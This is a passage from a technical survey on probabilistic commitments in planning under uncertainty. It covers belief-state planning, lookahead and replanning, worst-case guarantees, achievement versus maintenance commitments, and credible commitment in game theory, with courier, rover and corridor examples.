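*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) illustrates the update with a deck of three cards in which either card 1 or card 2 appears twice. The player initially assigns probability 3/4 to card 2 being the duplicate. Drawing card 2 raises this to 6/7, since a deck with two copies yields that card twice as often as a deck with one. Drawing card 1 lowers it to 3/5. The player doesn't need to remember the order of the draws, because the current probabilities contain everything in the history that helps predict the next draw.

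The belief state therefore restores the Markov property, so a provider that treats beliefs as states faces an ordinary decision process. The reward for an action is the average of the candidates' rewards, weighted by μ. This process is hard to solve because the number of beliefs can be very large. Zhang and colleagues counted about a hundred million in a small problem with nine cells, three rocks of unknown value and six steps. According to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), exact planning with beliefs over a finite horizon is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time.

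Uncertainty can reduce an agent's reward more than its constraint does. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares three planners for an agent that crosses a grid with unsafe cells and must keep its expected cost below about 0.692. The agent knows the process, but its observations are noisy, so it is unsure of its position. Under the constraint, its reward is about 3.43. Removing the constraint raises this to 3.90, while keeping the constraint and letting the agent see its position raises it to 4.16. The uncertain agent tends to stay near the edge of the grid, where a mistake about its position is less dangerous.

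### Three ways to plan

Zhang and colleagues developed methods that differ in how much future learning they take into account.

**Full lookahead.** The provider lists every belief it could reach before the horizon, then solves the committed agent's linear program using beliefs in place of states. The commitment constraint adds up the probabilities of all beliefs whose state is in Φ at time T. If the commitment is feasible, the program finds an optimal policy within the committed set, which includes policies that use the whole history.

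With **no lookahead**, the provider chooses its actions from the current state alone and ignores what it learns. If only the rewards are unknown, it can average the candidates' rewards using the initial probabilities and solve one ordinary program. If the transition probabilities are unknown too, it must find one memoryless policy for all the candidates, which is a harder, non-convex problem. In the gate example, this method gives −1.4 for a promise of 0.5.

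With a lookahead of L steps, the provider plans its first L actions as a function of its belief. After that, its plan depends on the current state and the belief it held at step L, which it no longer updates. Setting L to 0 gives the method without lookahead, and setting L to the horizon gives full lookahead.

A provider that looks only a few steps ahead can make up for this by planning again as it goes. The iterative version works as follows:

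1. Find the best policy with a lookahead of L steps that satisfies the commitment.
2. Follow it for I steps, where I is at most L, and update the belief after each one.
3. Calculate the residual requirement at the new belief.
4. Plan again from there, with that requirement in place of ρ.
5. Repeat until the horizon, dropping the requirement once time T has passed.

The residual requirement ensures that the whole procedure keeps the original commitment, however often the provider replans.

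### When looking further ahead helps

Some lookahead is never worse than none, provided that a policy without lookahead can satisfy the commitment. A provider that looks L steps ahead can ignore what it learns, so it can follow any policy that a provider without lookahead can.

If only the rewards are unknown, each additional step of lookahead also leaves the provider at least as well off. A provider with a lookahead of L + 1 plans its later actions around a newer belief and forgets the older one, but this does no harm when the transition probabilities are known. The provider can then choose its later actions at random in the right proportions to visit every state as often as it would have with the older belief.

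When the transition probabilities are unknown, an extra step can make the provider worse off. Zhang and colleagues prove this with an example in which an agent has four moves. The first takes it to location 1 or location 2 with equal probability, and the next takes it from either one to location 3. It then chooses "up" or "down" twice:

- Moving to the upper side both times leads to location 6.
- Moving to the lower side both times leads to location 9.
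- One move to each side leads to location 7 or 8, where the penalty is unlimited.

The controls work normally with probability 0.8, in which case location 6 gives a reward of 1. Otherwise, with probability 0.2, the controls are reversed and location 6 gives no reward. The agent has promised to reach location 9 with probability 0.5.

With a lookahead of one step, the agent bases its plan on whether it went through location 1 or location 2. It chooses "up" twice after location 1 and "down" twice after location 2. It reaches 9 from location 1 if the controls are reversed and from location 2 if they are normal, so it gets there half the time either way. Its expected reward is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4.

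With a lookahead of two steps, the agent plans around the belief it holds at location 3, which is the same whichever way it got there. Its last two choices can now depend only on where it is. If it always chooses "up", it reaches 9 only when the controls are reversed. The probability of that is 0.2, so this policy breaks the promise. If it chooses at random at location 3, it may end up on the upper side because "up" worked normally or because "down" was reversed. It doesn't remember which, so it can't tell which second move is safe. The only policy left is to choose "down" both times. This reaches 9 with probability 0.8 but never earns a reward, so the extra step of lookahead reduces the agent's expected reward from 0.4 to 0.

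Looking ahead a third step would restore the 0.4. The agent can make its first real choice at random at location 3, learn from it whether the controls are reversed, and then repeat or correct the move. The loss at two steps came from replacing a useful memory (location 1 or 2) with a belief that contained no new information.

Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the longest feasible lookahead when only rewards are unknown. If the transition probabilities are also unknown, they recommend using full lookahead where possible and otherwise choosing L based on knowledge of the particular problem. In the one experiment where they varied L over its whole range with unknown transitions, more lookahead never made the results worse.

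### Gate Control

The 2016 experiment by Zhang and colleagues used a harder version of the gate problem, with two unreliable switches. One opens the gate with probability 0.7 at each attempt, and the other with probability 0.5. An enemy may approach the better switch. After each time step, with probability 0.2, the reward there falls by 3 and the rewards in nearby cells fall by 0.01. The user can wait for the gate or take a longer way round. The robot makes the user one promise before the mission, because any message during it might give them away.

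Zhang and colleagues searched for the promise with the highest joint reward, trying probabilities at intervals of 0.02, under three methods: full lookahead, no lookahead, and an early form of replanning. All three did best with a promise for time 4. The best probability was 0.62 with full lookahead and 0.5 with the other two methods, which take less computation.

The paper does not give the plan behind the 0.62, but a simple plan would explain it. The robot sees two rewards before it has to choose a switch, and the enemy stays away through both steps with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the robot uses the better switch when the enemy has stayed away and the safer switch otherwise, the gate opens with probability 0.64 × 0.7 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.628, and 0.62 is the highest value on the grid that this plan can meet. The 0.5 matches a robot that always uses the safer switch. If this is right, the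 robot could promise a higher probability because it planned for what it would learn.

A provider that replans may prefer to promise less. In an earlier version of the experiment, with a promise for time 5, Durfee and Singh found that the replanning robot did best when it promised a probability of about 0.75, while the other two methods did best at about 0.9. They call this hedging. A weaker promise leaves the robot more policies to choose from after it has learned something.

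The replanning figures from these early experiments deserve less weight than the others because they depend on the flawed rule for changing plans that Zhang and colleagues later replaced.

### RockSample and Change Detection

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested the corrected method on RockSample, a standard problem in which a rover explores a grid of rocks. Each rock is good or bad with equal probability. The rover gains 1 point for sampling a good rock and loses 1 point for sampling a bad one. It can check a rock with a sensor that is right 90% of the time at the rock, 70% from the next cell and 50% from further away, which is no better than a guess. Its commitment is to leave the grid by the last time step with probability 1.

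On a grid of four by four cells with four rocks and 15 steps, the rover has just enough time to check three rocks properly, sample the good ones and leave. About half of them will be good, so the best possible reward is close to 1.5. The methods compared as follows:

| Lookahead L | Replans every | Average reward | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 0.00 | 4 |
| 3 | Never | 0.60 | 23 |
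| 4 | Never | 0.90 | 113 |
| 1 | 1 step | 0.74 | 83 |
| 2 | 2 steps | 1.31 | 132 |
| 2 | 1 step | 1.32 | 482 |
| 3 | 3 steps | 1.34 | 634 |

Without lookahead the rover earns nothing, because an unchecked rock is worth 0 on average and the rover cannot act on its sensor readings. Lookahead alone reached 0.90 before the computer ran out of memory at L = 5. Replanning every two steps with a lookahead of only two gave 1.31 in about the same time.

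The experiment is good evidence that replanning saves computation, but it is an easy test of the commitment. When the promised probability is 1, the residual requirement is also 1 at every step, so the rover never has to decide how to divide its permitted failures among different futures.

In Change Detection, an agent watches for a hidden change and must sound an alarm soon after it happens, since the reward shrinks by a fifth with each step of delay. Its commitment allows some failures, as it promises only that the probability of a false alarm will be at most 0.2. Over 50 steps, an agent that looked ten steps ahead and never replanned earned a reward of 0.16 and needed 761 seconds of computation. An agent that looked four steps ahead and replanned at every step earned 0.28 and needed 16 seconds. When it replanned only every four steps, it earned 0.09, the same as when it never replanned.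 Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agent has to replan often here because new evidence arrives at every step, whereas the rover learns something only when it checks a rock.

### Commitments that must hold in every environment

The commitments so far in this section hold on average over the candidate processes, so a provider may concentrate its failures in one of them. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent in a small maze that is equally likely to be empty, to contain food or to contain a fire. The agent has promised to reach the exit by the last step with probability at least 0.5. It leaves if the maze is empty or on fire, so it reaches the exit with probability 2/3, and it stays to eat if there is food. If the maze contains food, a recipient waiting at the exit has no chance of seeing the agent.

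In 2017, Zhang and colleagues defined a stricter commitment for a provider that has a list of candidate processes but no probabilities for them. Its policy must satisfy

Pr(S_T ∈ Φ | S_0 = s₀, k; π) ≥ ρ for every candidate k.

Suppose the courier reaches B with probability 0.95 if a bridge is open and 0.7 if it is closed, and the bridge is open with probability 0.8. The courier can then promise a delivery probability of up to 0.9 on average, but only 0.7 if the promise must hold whether or not the bridge is open.

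If the courier promises the client a 0.6 chance on average, it can deliver on two visits to B in three, and it expects to earn 3.6. If it promises 0.6 whether the bridge is open or closed, and never finds out which, it has to allow for the worse road and deliver on six visits in seven, so it expects only about 2.1. If it learns on the way whether the bridge is open, it can deliver on 12 visits in 19 when it is open and on six in seven when it is closed. The client's chance is then exactly 0.6 in both cases, and the courier again expects 3.6. Learning about the bridge therefore lets the courier give the stronger guarantee without reducing its expected earnings.

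Bordais and Raskin prove that the highest probability of success an agent can guarantee in every environment equals the best average it can achieve under the least favourable initial probabilities. For the courier, the least favourable assumption is that the bridge is certainly closed, which gives 0.7. The least favourable assumption can also divide the probability between environments. If the card player has to guess after one draw, naming the card it drew is right with probability 2/3 whichever deck it has. A player that was sure of the deck could always guess correctly, so the hardest case is an even chance of each deck.

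The two guarantees are equivalent when the promised probability is 1 and every candidate has a nonzero initial probability. If a policy could fail in even one candidate, its average probability of success would be below 1. The rover's promise to leave the grid is therefore equally strong under both definitions.

### Regret and the Twin-States problem

Without probabilities for the candidates, the provider cannot calculate an expected reward over them. Zhang and colleagues instead have it look for the policy in the committed set with the smallest maximum regret over the candidates. A policy's regret in candidate k is the difference between the reward it earns there and the reward of the best policy for k that keeps the commitment.

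The Twin-States example has two states, A and B. The provider starts in A and has promised to be in A at the end. It can move between the states for no reward, or stay and take one of two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 2 in A and 3 in B. The other action has a fixed but unknown reward, which is 1, 3 or 5 in A and 0, 2 or 4 in B.

With only two steps, the best deterministic policy tries the unknown action first and then repeats whichever action has the higher reward. Its largest regret is 1, which occurs when the unknown reward is 1 and the provider forgoes the safe reward of 2. The provider can reduce its largest expected regret to 6/7 by following this policy with probability 6/7 and otherwise taking the safe action twice. Its expected regret is then the same whether the unknown reward is 1 (6/7 × 1) or 5 (1/7 × 6). So a provider may need to randomize even when every candidate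 process is deterministic and the promise is to succeed with certainty. It randomizes to limit its regret when a reward is unknown, whereas the courier randomized to avoid delivering more often than it had promised.

Zhang and colleagues compared deterministic versions of their methods with two simple rules over longer horizons. One rule minimizes the possible regret of the next action alone. The other finds the best policy for each candidate and follows the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

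| Method | 5 steps | 9 steps | 13 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize regret one action at a time | 5 | 13 | 21 |
| Best policy for a single candidate | 7 | 19 | 31 |
| No lookahead | 6 | 15 | 22 |
| Lookahead of 1 or 2 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Lookahead of 3 or more | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Lookahead of 1 with replanning | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The provider can learn both unknown rewards in three steps by trying the unknown action in A, moving to B and trying it there. The regret of 5 arises when both rewards are as low as possible. Over 13 steps, a provider that knew this in advance would go straight to B, take the safe action 11 times for a total of 33, and return. The provider that explores earns 1 in A and nothing from its test in B, then takes the safe action nine times and returns, for a total of 28. The regret from exploring stays at 5 however long the process lasts, while the regret from not exploring grows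 with the number of steps.

When a provider with a worst-case commitment replans, it calculates a separate residual requirement for each candidate it has not ruled out. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a maze with an unknown number of slippery cells, where the agent had promised to finish in a particular cell with probability 0.6. Replanning again helped when the lookahead was short, but a long lookahead gave more regret than a medium one. They had restricted the agent to deterministic policies, so it had to rely on chance events, such as where it slipped, to vary its later behaviour. With a long lookahead, it planned around newer information and could no longer use these events.

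A provider without probabilities also loses information because it records only which candidates remain possible, not how well each one fits the observations. In an example from the same paper, an agent passes through state 1 nine times in ten under one candidate and one time in ten under the other, and must later guess which candidate is true. Seeing state 1 is strong evidence for the first candidate but doesn't rule out the second. An agent with a lookahead of one step plans around the state it passed through and keeps its maximum regret to 0.1. With a lookahead of two steps, it plans around a list that still contains both candidates, and its maximum regret rises to 0.5. Full lookahead is no better, because the list never changes before the agent has to guess.

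## What another agent can rely on

When a provider that replans as it learns makes a promise, it may not yet know which policy it will follow, and the recipient knows even less. A client told that its parcel will arrive by noon with probability at least 0.8 still doesn't know whether the parcel is likely to come at ten o'clock or just before noon. That matters if the client has to decide at nine whether to stay in or go out. The commitment only covers the probability of arrival by noon, so the client must make assumptions about other times before it can plan.

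### Influence

The client needs to know only how the courier affects it. *Influence-Based Policy Abstraction for Weakly-Coupled Dec-POMDPs* (Witwicki and Durfee) argues that agents whose choices are mostly independent can coordinate their influences on one another instead of their full policies. *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek, 2020) gives the example of a rover that moves more reliably when a satellite has sent it a route. The satellite's decisions depend on its battery and perhaps on other rovers, but the rover needs only the probability that a route will come next. It should remember when earlier routes came, because those times are evidence about the battery. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) extends the idea to a very general class of problems, in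 which an agent can leave out the hidden variables without losing any value.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2023), in *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments*, study a simple case. The recipient's state has a part l that it controls and a part u that only the provider can change, such as whether a gate is open. The recipient's transition probabilities are then a product:

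P(l′, u′ | l, u, a) = P_u(u′ | u) × P_l(l′ | l, u, a).

The first factor, P_u, is the provider's influence, and it does not depend on the recipient's action a. The condition u is either u⁺, which the recipient prefers, or u⁻, and it changes at most once. The influence therefore amounts to a list of the probabilities that u⁺ holds at each time step, and these probabilities either never fall or never rise. A commitment gives the recipient a minimum for one of them.

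Congeduti and colleagues prove a general limit on how much an agent can lose by planning with the wrong influence. The loss is at most 2h²|R|ε, where h is the horizon, |R| is the largest reward or penalty in one step, and ε is the largest error in the predicted probabilities (the sum of the absolute differences, which is at most 2). Over ten steps with rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 200ε. No agent could lose more than 20 in such a process, so the limit is informative only if ε is below 0.1. A recipient that knows only one number in the list may have a much larger error than that.

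### Achievement and maintenance

In an achievement commitment, u⁻ holds at the start and the provider promises to bring about u⁺ by time T. In a maintenance commitment, u⁺ already holds and the provider promises to keep it in place until T, after which the commitment no longer binds it. For example, a cleaning robot may promise to leave a door open for a while, although it wants to shut the door to clean behind it. Even if the robot starts cleaning elsewhere, it may cause a draught that blows the door shut.

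Both commitments require Pr(u_T = u⁺) ≥ ρ, so they add the same constraint to the provider's linear program. Yet earlier researchers had found it much harder to coordinate agents through maintenance commitments. Zhang and colleagues argue that the difficulty lies with the recipient, whereas the earlier researchers had assumed that providers have trouble finding good policies for these commitments.

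Their definition makes any lapse final, because u can change only once. *Maintenance commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2023) argues that definitions of this kind leave out many real cases of maintenance. A gardener who promises to keep a lawn green may let it turn brown and then restore it, and a manufacturer who promises to keep an aircraft engine running will sometimes have to repair it. On Telang and colleagues' account, an agent keeps a maintenance commitment if it re-establishes the condition after a lapse. This suits a homeowner, who can put up with a brown lawn for a week, better than a recipient that needs the condition to hold at a particular moment. Zhang and colleagues would treat a lapse and a repair as a maintenance commitment followed by an achievement commitment.

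### Waiting for a condition to come about

The recipient of an achievement commitment can assume that the condition will come about at time T, with probability ρ, and at no other time. *Towards Using Promises for Multi-Agent Cooperation in Goal Reasoning* (Swoboda, Hofmann and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar assumption in planning for robots. Robots can promise that certain facts will become true, and the other robots' planners treat each promised fact as becoming true at a set time. A robot can then plan to empty a machine that another robot is still running.

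Zhang and colleagues show that this assumption limits the recipient's loss. They make three assumptions of their own:

- Other things being equal, the recipient never earns less under u⁺ than under u⁻.
- The recipient has an optimal policy whose actions under u⁻ would have the same effects under u⁺. A robot that thinks a door is shut plans moves within its own room, and these work equally well if the door is open.
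- The provider does exactly what it promised. The probability of u⁺ at T is ρ and no higher, and after T the provider neither brings the condition about late nor keeps it in place for longer.

The last assumption is that a provider won't exceed its commitment. The argument for it is that a provider that finds the commitment burdensome has no reason to exceed it, and one that couldn't help exceeding it would have promised more in the first place.

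Let V⁺ be the most the recipient could earn if u⁺ always held, and V⁻ the most it could earn if u⁺ never held. The recipient's loss, compared with what it would have earned had it known the true influence, is at most V⁺ − V⁻. The proof has three steps:

1. The recipient's plan earns at least as much in reality as it expected. If the condition comes about early, the recipient can carry on as though it hadn't, or switch to something better.
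2. The recipient expected at least V⁻, because it could have planned never to use the condition.
3. No policy earns more than V⁺.

A recipient that ignored the commitment would also earn at least V⁻, so it would satisfy this bound too. The first step is therefore more useful than the bound. A recipient that relies on an achievement commitment in this way can expect at least the reward it planned for.

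The loss can be as large as the bound allows. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a corridor of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, with a gate between cells 0 and 1. The recipient starts in cell 3 and loses 1 for every step until it reaches either end. If the gate were always open, the recipient would go left for a total reward of −3, and if the gate were always closed, it would go right for a total of −6, so V⁺ − V⁻ = 3.

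Suppose the provider has promised that the gate will certainly be open by time 6, and the recipient assumes that it will open at time 6. On that assumption, the recipient can reach cell 0 at time 7 or cell 9 at time 6, so it goes right. The gate opens at time 2, when the recipient is in cell 5, five moves from the left end and four from the right. The recipient keeps going right and earns −6, when going left from the start would have earned −3. If the gate had opened one step sooner, the recipient would have turned round in cell 4 and earned −5.

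### Relying on a condition that already holds

For a maintenance commitment, the recipient correspondingly assumes that the condition will lapse at the first step with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise last until just after T. As with an achievement commitment, this assumption gives the condition the shortest expected duration that the commitment allows.

Suppose the gate in the corridor is open at the start, and the provider has promised that it will still be open at time 4 with a probability barely above 0. The gate will close at time 4, so the recipient could walk straight to cell 0 and arrive at time 3. But the recipient expects the gate to close at once, so it steps right, into cell 4. The gate is still open, which under the recipient's assumption means it will stay open until after time 4, so the recipient turns round. It reaches cell 1 at time 4, just as the gate closes, and cannot get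 to the other end of the corridor before the process stops at time 10. It earns about −10 instead of −3.

Zhang and colleagues report a loss of 8.8 with a horizon of 20, which gives the recipient time to walk all the way back. Longer corridors increase the loss without changing the bound. If the recipient starts 30 cells from the left end and 33 from the right, V⁺ − V⁻ is still 3, but the same mistake leads to a loss of 63.

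The recipient's assumption was pessimistic about how long the gate would stay open, but it misled the recipient because it was optimistic about how soon the recipient would know. Under that assumption, the gate can close only at the first step or after T, so a gate that is open at time 1 is safe. In reality, the gate being open at time 1 was almost no evidence that it would be open at time 4. An achievement commitment avoids this problem, because a recipient that sees the gate open early can rely on it from then on. With a maintenance commitment, the worst time for the gate to close is just before the recipient reaches it, when the recipient has already made nearly the whole journey.

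The example uses a very weak promise. Had the provider promised to keep the gate open until time 3 with certainty, as it was going to do anyway, the recipient would have gone straight to cell 0. But stronger promises can also fail, as can other ways of filling in the missing probabilities. Zhang and colleagues tried four alternatives:

- **Longest duration:** the condition comes about at the first step, or lasts until T.
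- **Constant chance:** the condition has the same chance of changing at every step up to T.
- **Lowest value:** the condition changes at the single time that leaves the recipient's best plan worth least.
- **Smallest regret:** the recipient picks the single time for which the resulting plan has the smallest maximum regret over all the times when the condition might really change.

They searched variants of the corridor, some with a reward at the left end, for cases in which the loss exceeded V⁺ − V⁻:

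| Assumption | Achievement: loss (V⁺ − V⁻) | Maintenance: loss (V⁺ − V⁻) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest duration | Never exceeds the bound | 8.8 (3) |
| Longest duration | 4.7 (4) | About 4 (3) |
| Constant chance | 4.0 (3) | 3.3 (3) |
| Lowest value | Never exceeds the bound | 14.9 (12) |
| Smallest regret | 5.8 (4) | 8.8 (3) |

For achievement commitments, the lowest-value assumption is the same as the shortest-duration one, since a later opening is never better for the recipient. For maintenance commitments, all five assumptions can fail. The loss of 14.9 came from a promise with ρ = 0.3.

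Zhang and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that no assumption would bound the loss of a recipient that uses a maintenance commitment. A recipient that ignores the commitment and acts as though u⁻ held throughout still earns at least V⁻, so it loses at most V⁺ − V⁻. In the corridor it would walk right and lose 3. Nobody has found a way to benefit from a maintenance commitment while keeping that guarantee.

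For any single time up to T at which the condition might change, Zhang and colleagues construct a provider whose own best policy includes changing it then. A recipient therefore can't dismiss the bad cases by assuming that no sensible provider would behave that way, although the construction doesn't show that such providers are common.

### How large the losses are in practice

To find out, Zhang and colleagues generated 2,500 random pairs of agents. The recipient walked the corridor from a random cell, with a random reward for reaching the left end. The provider had ten states and three actions, and it earned less by helping. Each pair then adopted the commitment that was best for the provider, for the recipient or for the two together. There were four versions of the provider, which differed in how easily it could change the condition. The table gives the range over the four versions of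 the average loss, as a percentage of V⁺ − V⁻, for commitments that were best for the two together:

| Assumption | Achievement | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest duration | 0.01–0.27% | 0.68–4.00% |
| Longest duration | 14.81–32.40% | 8.12–50.00% |
| Constant chance | 0.01–52.79% | 0.45–7.56% |
| Lowest value | 0.01–0.27% | 0.52–10.82% |
| Smallest regret | 6.01–9.67% | 4.72–7.56% |

For achievement, the recipient lost at most 0.40% on average under the shortest-duration assumption, whichever agent the commitment favoured. The loss was as small under the constant-chance assumption in some versions, but it exceeded half of V⁺ − V⁻ when the provider could change the condition almost at will, probably because such a provider puts off helping until the deadline.

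No assumption was reliably good for maintenance commitments. Under the shortest-duration assumption, the loss was at most 4% when the commitment was best for both agents, but between 6% and 23% when it was best for the provider. The contrast is therefore smaller in practice than in theory. A recipient usually loses little if it has some say in the commitment, but may lose much more if it accepts whatever suits the provider.

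In a separate set of trials with fixed starting cells, the loss was larger when the deadline was later and when the condition was more likely to change before then. Both make the recipient more likely to guess wrong.

### Choosing a commitment together

The provider would like a late deadline and a low probability, while the recipient would like the reverse. Xuan and Lesser (1999) proposed a framework in which agents negotiate over uncertain commitments. In their paper on querying, Zhang and colleagues consider agents that want the highest total reward and don't mind which of them receives it. For an achievement commitment with deadline T and probability ρ, the joint value is

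v(T, ρ) = v_provider(T, ρ) + v_recipient(T, ρ).

The provider's value is what it earns from its best policy in the committed set. The recipient's value is what it expects to earn under the shortest-duration assumption, so if the three assumptions above hold, the joint value doesn't overstate what the recipient will earn.

For a fixed deadline, the provider's value falls as ρ rises, in straight segments that get steeper. The recipient's value rises, also in straight segments that get steeper, because the recipient chooses the plan with the highest expected value at each ρ. A plan's expected value is ρ times its reward if the condition comes about plus 1 − ρ times its reward if it does not, so it is a straight line in ρ. Within one of the provider's segments, the joint value is therefore a straight line plus a curve that bends upward, and its highest point is at one end. The agents therefore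 need to consider only the probabilities at the ends of the provider's segments.

Consider the courier that finds work worth 20 on one in nine visits to B. Suppose the client can either buy a substitute, worth 3 to the client, or wait for the parcel, which is worth 15 if it arrives and nothing otherwise.

| ρ | Courier | Client | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 3.0 | 13.1 |
| 0.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 11.3 |
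| 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.0 | 14.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 13.5 | 14.4 |

The best commitment is ρ = 0.8, where the courier would have to start refusing the better offers. A commitment of ρ = 0.2 is worse than none, because the courier gives up some of its own work for a parcel but the client gains nothing by waiting for it.

Usually neither agent knows the other's rewards. In the querying method, the provider has a list of possible recipients and a probability for each. It offers a small number k of commitments and states the reward it expects from each. The recipient adds its own expected reward to the provider's for each commitment and picks the one with the highest total. The provider makes the offers because only it knows which commitments it can keep.

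Suppose the courier thinks the parcel is equally likely to be worth 15 or 5 to the client. If the parcel is worth 5, making no commitment gives the best joint value, 13.1, while a promise of 0.8 gives 6.9. A courier deciding alone would promise nothing and expect a joint value of 13.1. If it lets the client choose between 0 and 0.8, the expected joint value rises to 14.0.

With many possible deadlines and probabilities, the provider can't try every set of k offers. It can instead build the set one offer at a time, each time adding the commitment that most increases the expected joint value. Each additional offer helps less when the set is already larger, and for functions of this kind the one-at-a-time method achieves at least

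1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k

of the value of the best possible set. This is 75% for two offers and about 67% for five. In the experiments the method did much better than that and came close to the best set.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*. A chef promises to put a chopped tomato on a plate by a certain time, but must also watch a pot that may boil over. A waiter delivers the food but prefers to stay near a diner. On a scale from 0 (no commitment) to 100 (a central planner that sees the whole kitchen), the agents scored 99.6 when the chef made two offers and 99.8 when it made five. A commitment chosen at random scored 14.5. The chef had to consider about five probabilities for each deadline, while an evenly spaced grid needed 28 to give comparable results.

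The choice of commitment mattered less in randomly generated problems, where the best commitment gave 90% of what a single planner controlling both agents could achieve, and a random one gave 82%. The remaining 10% was lost because the agents coordinated only through a single probability at a single time.

### Promising more than one moment

The provider could reduce the recipient's guesswork by promising probabilities for several moments. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) tried this in *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement*, with a provider that walks round a ring of four cells, one of which may open or close a gate. The provider gave the recipient probabilities for the first step, the halfway point and the deadline. This greatly reduced the recipient's loss for maintenance commitments. It made less difference for achievement commitments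 because the shortest-duration assumption already worked well for them.

Every additional promise can only shrink the provider's committed set. This matters most to a provider that expects to learn. The rover that promised to leave the grid by the last step could spend its time on whichever rocks turned out to be good. If it had also promised a probability of leaving by the halfway point, it might have had to abandon a good rock. The experiment with the ring measured only the recipient's loss, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how to weigh that loss against the provider's lost freedom.

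They also ask which moments are worth specifying. In the corridor, one moment is enough if it is when the recipient would pass through the gate. The recipient knows when that is, but the provider may not, so the recipient would have to ask for a promise about that moment. A recipient that hasn't yet decided when to use the condition would need promises about several moments, and the provider would have to keep them all even though the recipient will use only one.

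## Credible commitment in games

The client can plan around a promise only if the courier keeps it. Zhang, Durfee and Singh assume it will, because their agents already want to cooperate. Suppose the courier cares only about its own reward. It promises delivery with probability 0.8, the client waits for the parcel instead of buying a substitute, and the trip leads to B, where the courier can deliver and earn nothing or do its own work and earn 9. The client has already made its decision, so the courier loses nothing by breaking the promise. The promise was feasible, since some policies satisfy it, but it wasn't credible, because the courier has no reason to keep it when the time comes.

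A client that foresees this buys the substitute, which is worth 3 to it, and the courier earns 9 from its own work, for a total of 12. If the client could count on delivery whenever the trip led to B, it would wait for a parcel worth 15, and the total would be 14.4. The client would pay for a promise it could trust, so the courier loses by being unable to bind itself.

### Gaining by giving up options

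An agent can gain by removing its own options if doing so changes what other agents do. A lone agent with stable preferences never gains by removing options. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls finding this idea in graduate school, in reviews of a book on game theory, and then seeing it in foreign-aid negotiations under the Marshall Plan. In his words, "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate". An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy that sees this may decide not to fight.

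A buyer can gain in bargaining by making one of their own options worse. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $200,000 for a house, the seller would accept $150,000, and both know this, so any price in between is possible. The buyer then signs a contract with a third party that makes them forfeit $50,000 if they pay more than $160,000 for the house. The buyer will now refuse a price of $161,000, because the total cost would be $211,000, so the seller does best to accept $160,000.

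Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, take two conditions for a commitment to work from Schelling. The commitment must be irreversible, and the other side must reliably learn of it. If the buyer could cancel the contract, the seller would hold out for more. If the seller didn't know about the contract, it might sign its own contract forbidding any price below $190,000, and the sale would fall through.

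### Selten's test

Players also make threats and promises that nothing forces them to keep. The game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed that these are credible only if the player would still find them worth carrying out when the occasion arises. Strategies that meet this condition form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points the players don't expect to reach.

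An ordinary Nash equilibrium can depend on an empty threat. Suppose the client can see whether the courier has reached B, and threatens to sue if it doesn't deliver from there. A lawsuit would cost the courier 20 and the client 5, and the client would recover nothing. If the courier believes the threat, it delivers and the client never has to sue, so neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. But if the courier does its own work anyway, the client would lose 5 by suing, so it won't sue. A courier that realizes this will ignore the threat. The threat can still be part of a Nash equilibrium because the client never has to act on it, just as a policy can be optimal from the starting state despite a poor choice in a state it never reaches.

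*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) covers games in which players take turns, always know the earlier moves, and finish after finitely many moves. One can apply Selten's test to these games by working backward, as in Bellman's method, with each player choosing its best move. The courier's promise fails the test at the first step because the courier would break it at B.

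### What would make the courier deliver

If the courier needs tools for its own work, it could remove that option by leaving them at home. It would then have nothing better to do at B than deliver. The client can check for tools when the courier sets out, which is easier than checking what it does at B. But this method is wasteful. To deliver with probability 0.8, the courier would leave its tools behind on eight trips in nine and earn 9 on the remaining one, for an average of 1.0. The best policy in its committed set earns 1.8. The courier loses the other 0.8 because, without its tools, it can't work at C, where the client gains nothing from its being idle.

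A payment for delivery also changes the choice if it is at least 9, the amount the courier gives up by delivering. The client gains as long as the payment is below about 11.67, since it then expects more than the 3 it would get from the substitute. But a promise to pay is not credible by itself, because the client has no reason to pay once it has the parcel. If the client pays in advance, the courier has no reason to deliver, so they need somebody else to hold the money. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a player that can commit to such payments as well as to its own strategy.

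Reputation can replace the third party if the client and courier expect to meet again. Suppose the client pays the courier 10 before each trip, in return for delivery whenever the trip leads to B. The courier then earns 10.9 a trip, which is 1.9 more than it earns without the client. If it breaks its word at B, it gains 9 at once, but the client never hires it again. The courier keeps its word if it expects at least 4.7 further trips, which means the chance of another trip after each one must be at least 0.83. The client's refusal to rehire the courier passes Selten's test, because the client would otherwise be paying 10 to a courier it expects to cheat.

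The arrangement collapses if the client and the courier both know which trip will be the last. The courier will break its word on that trip, so the client won't pay for it. The courier then has no future business to protect on the trip before, so it will break its word there too, and so on back to the first.

### Breach penalties

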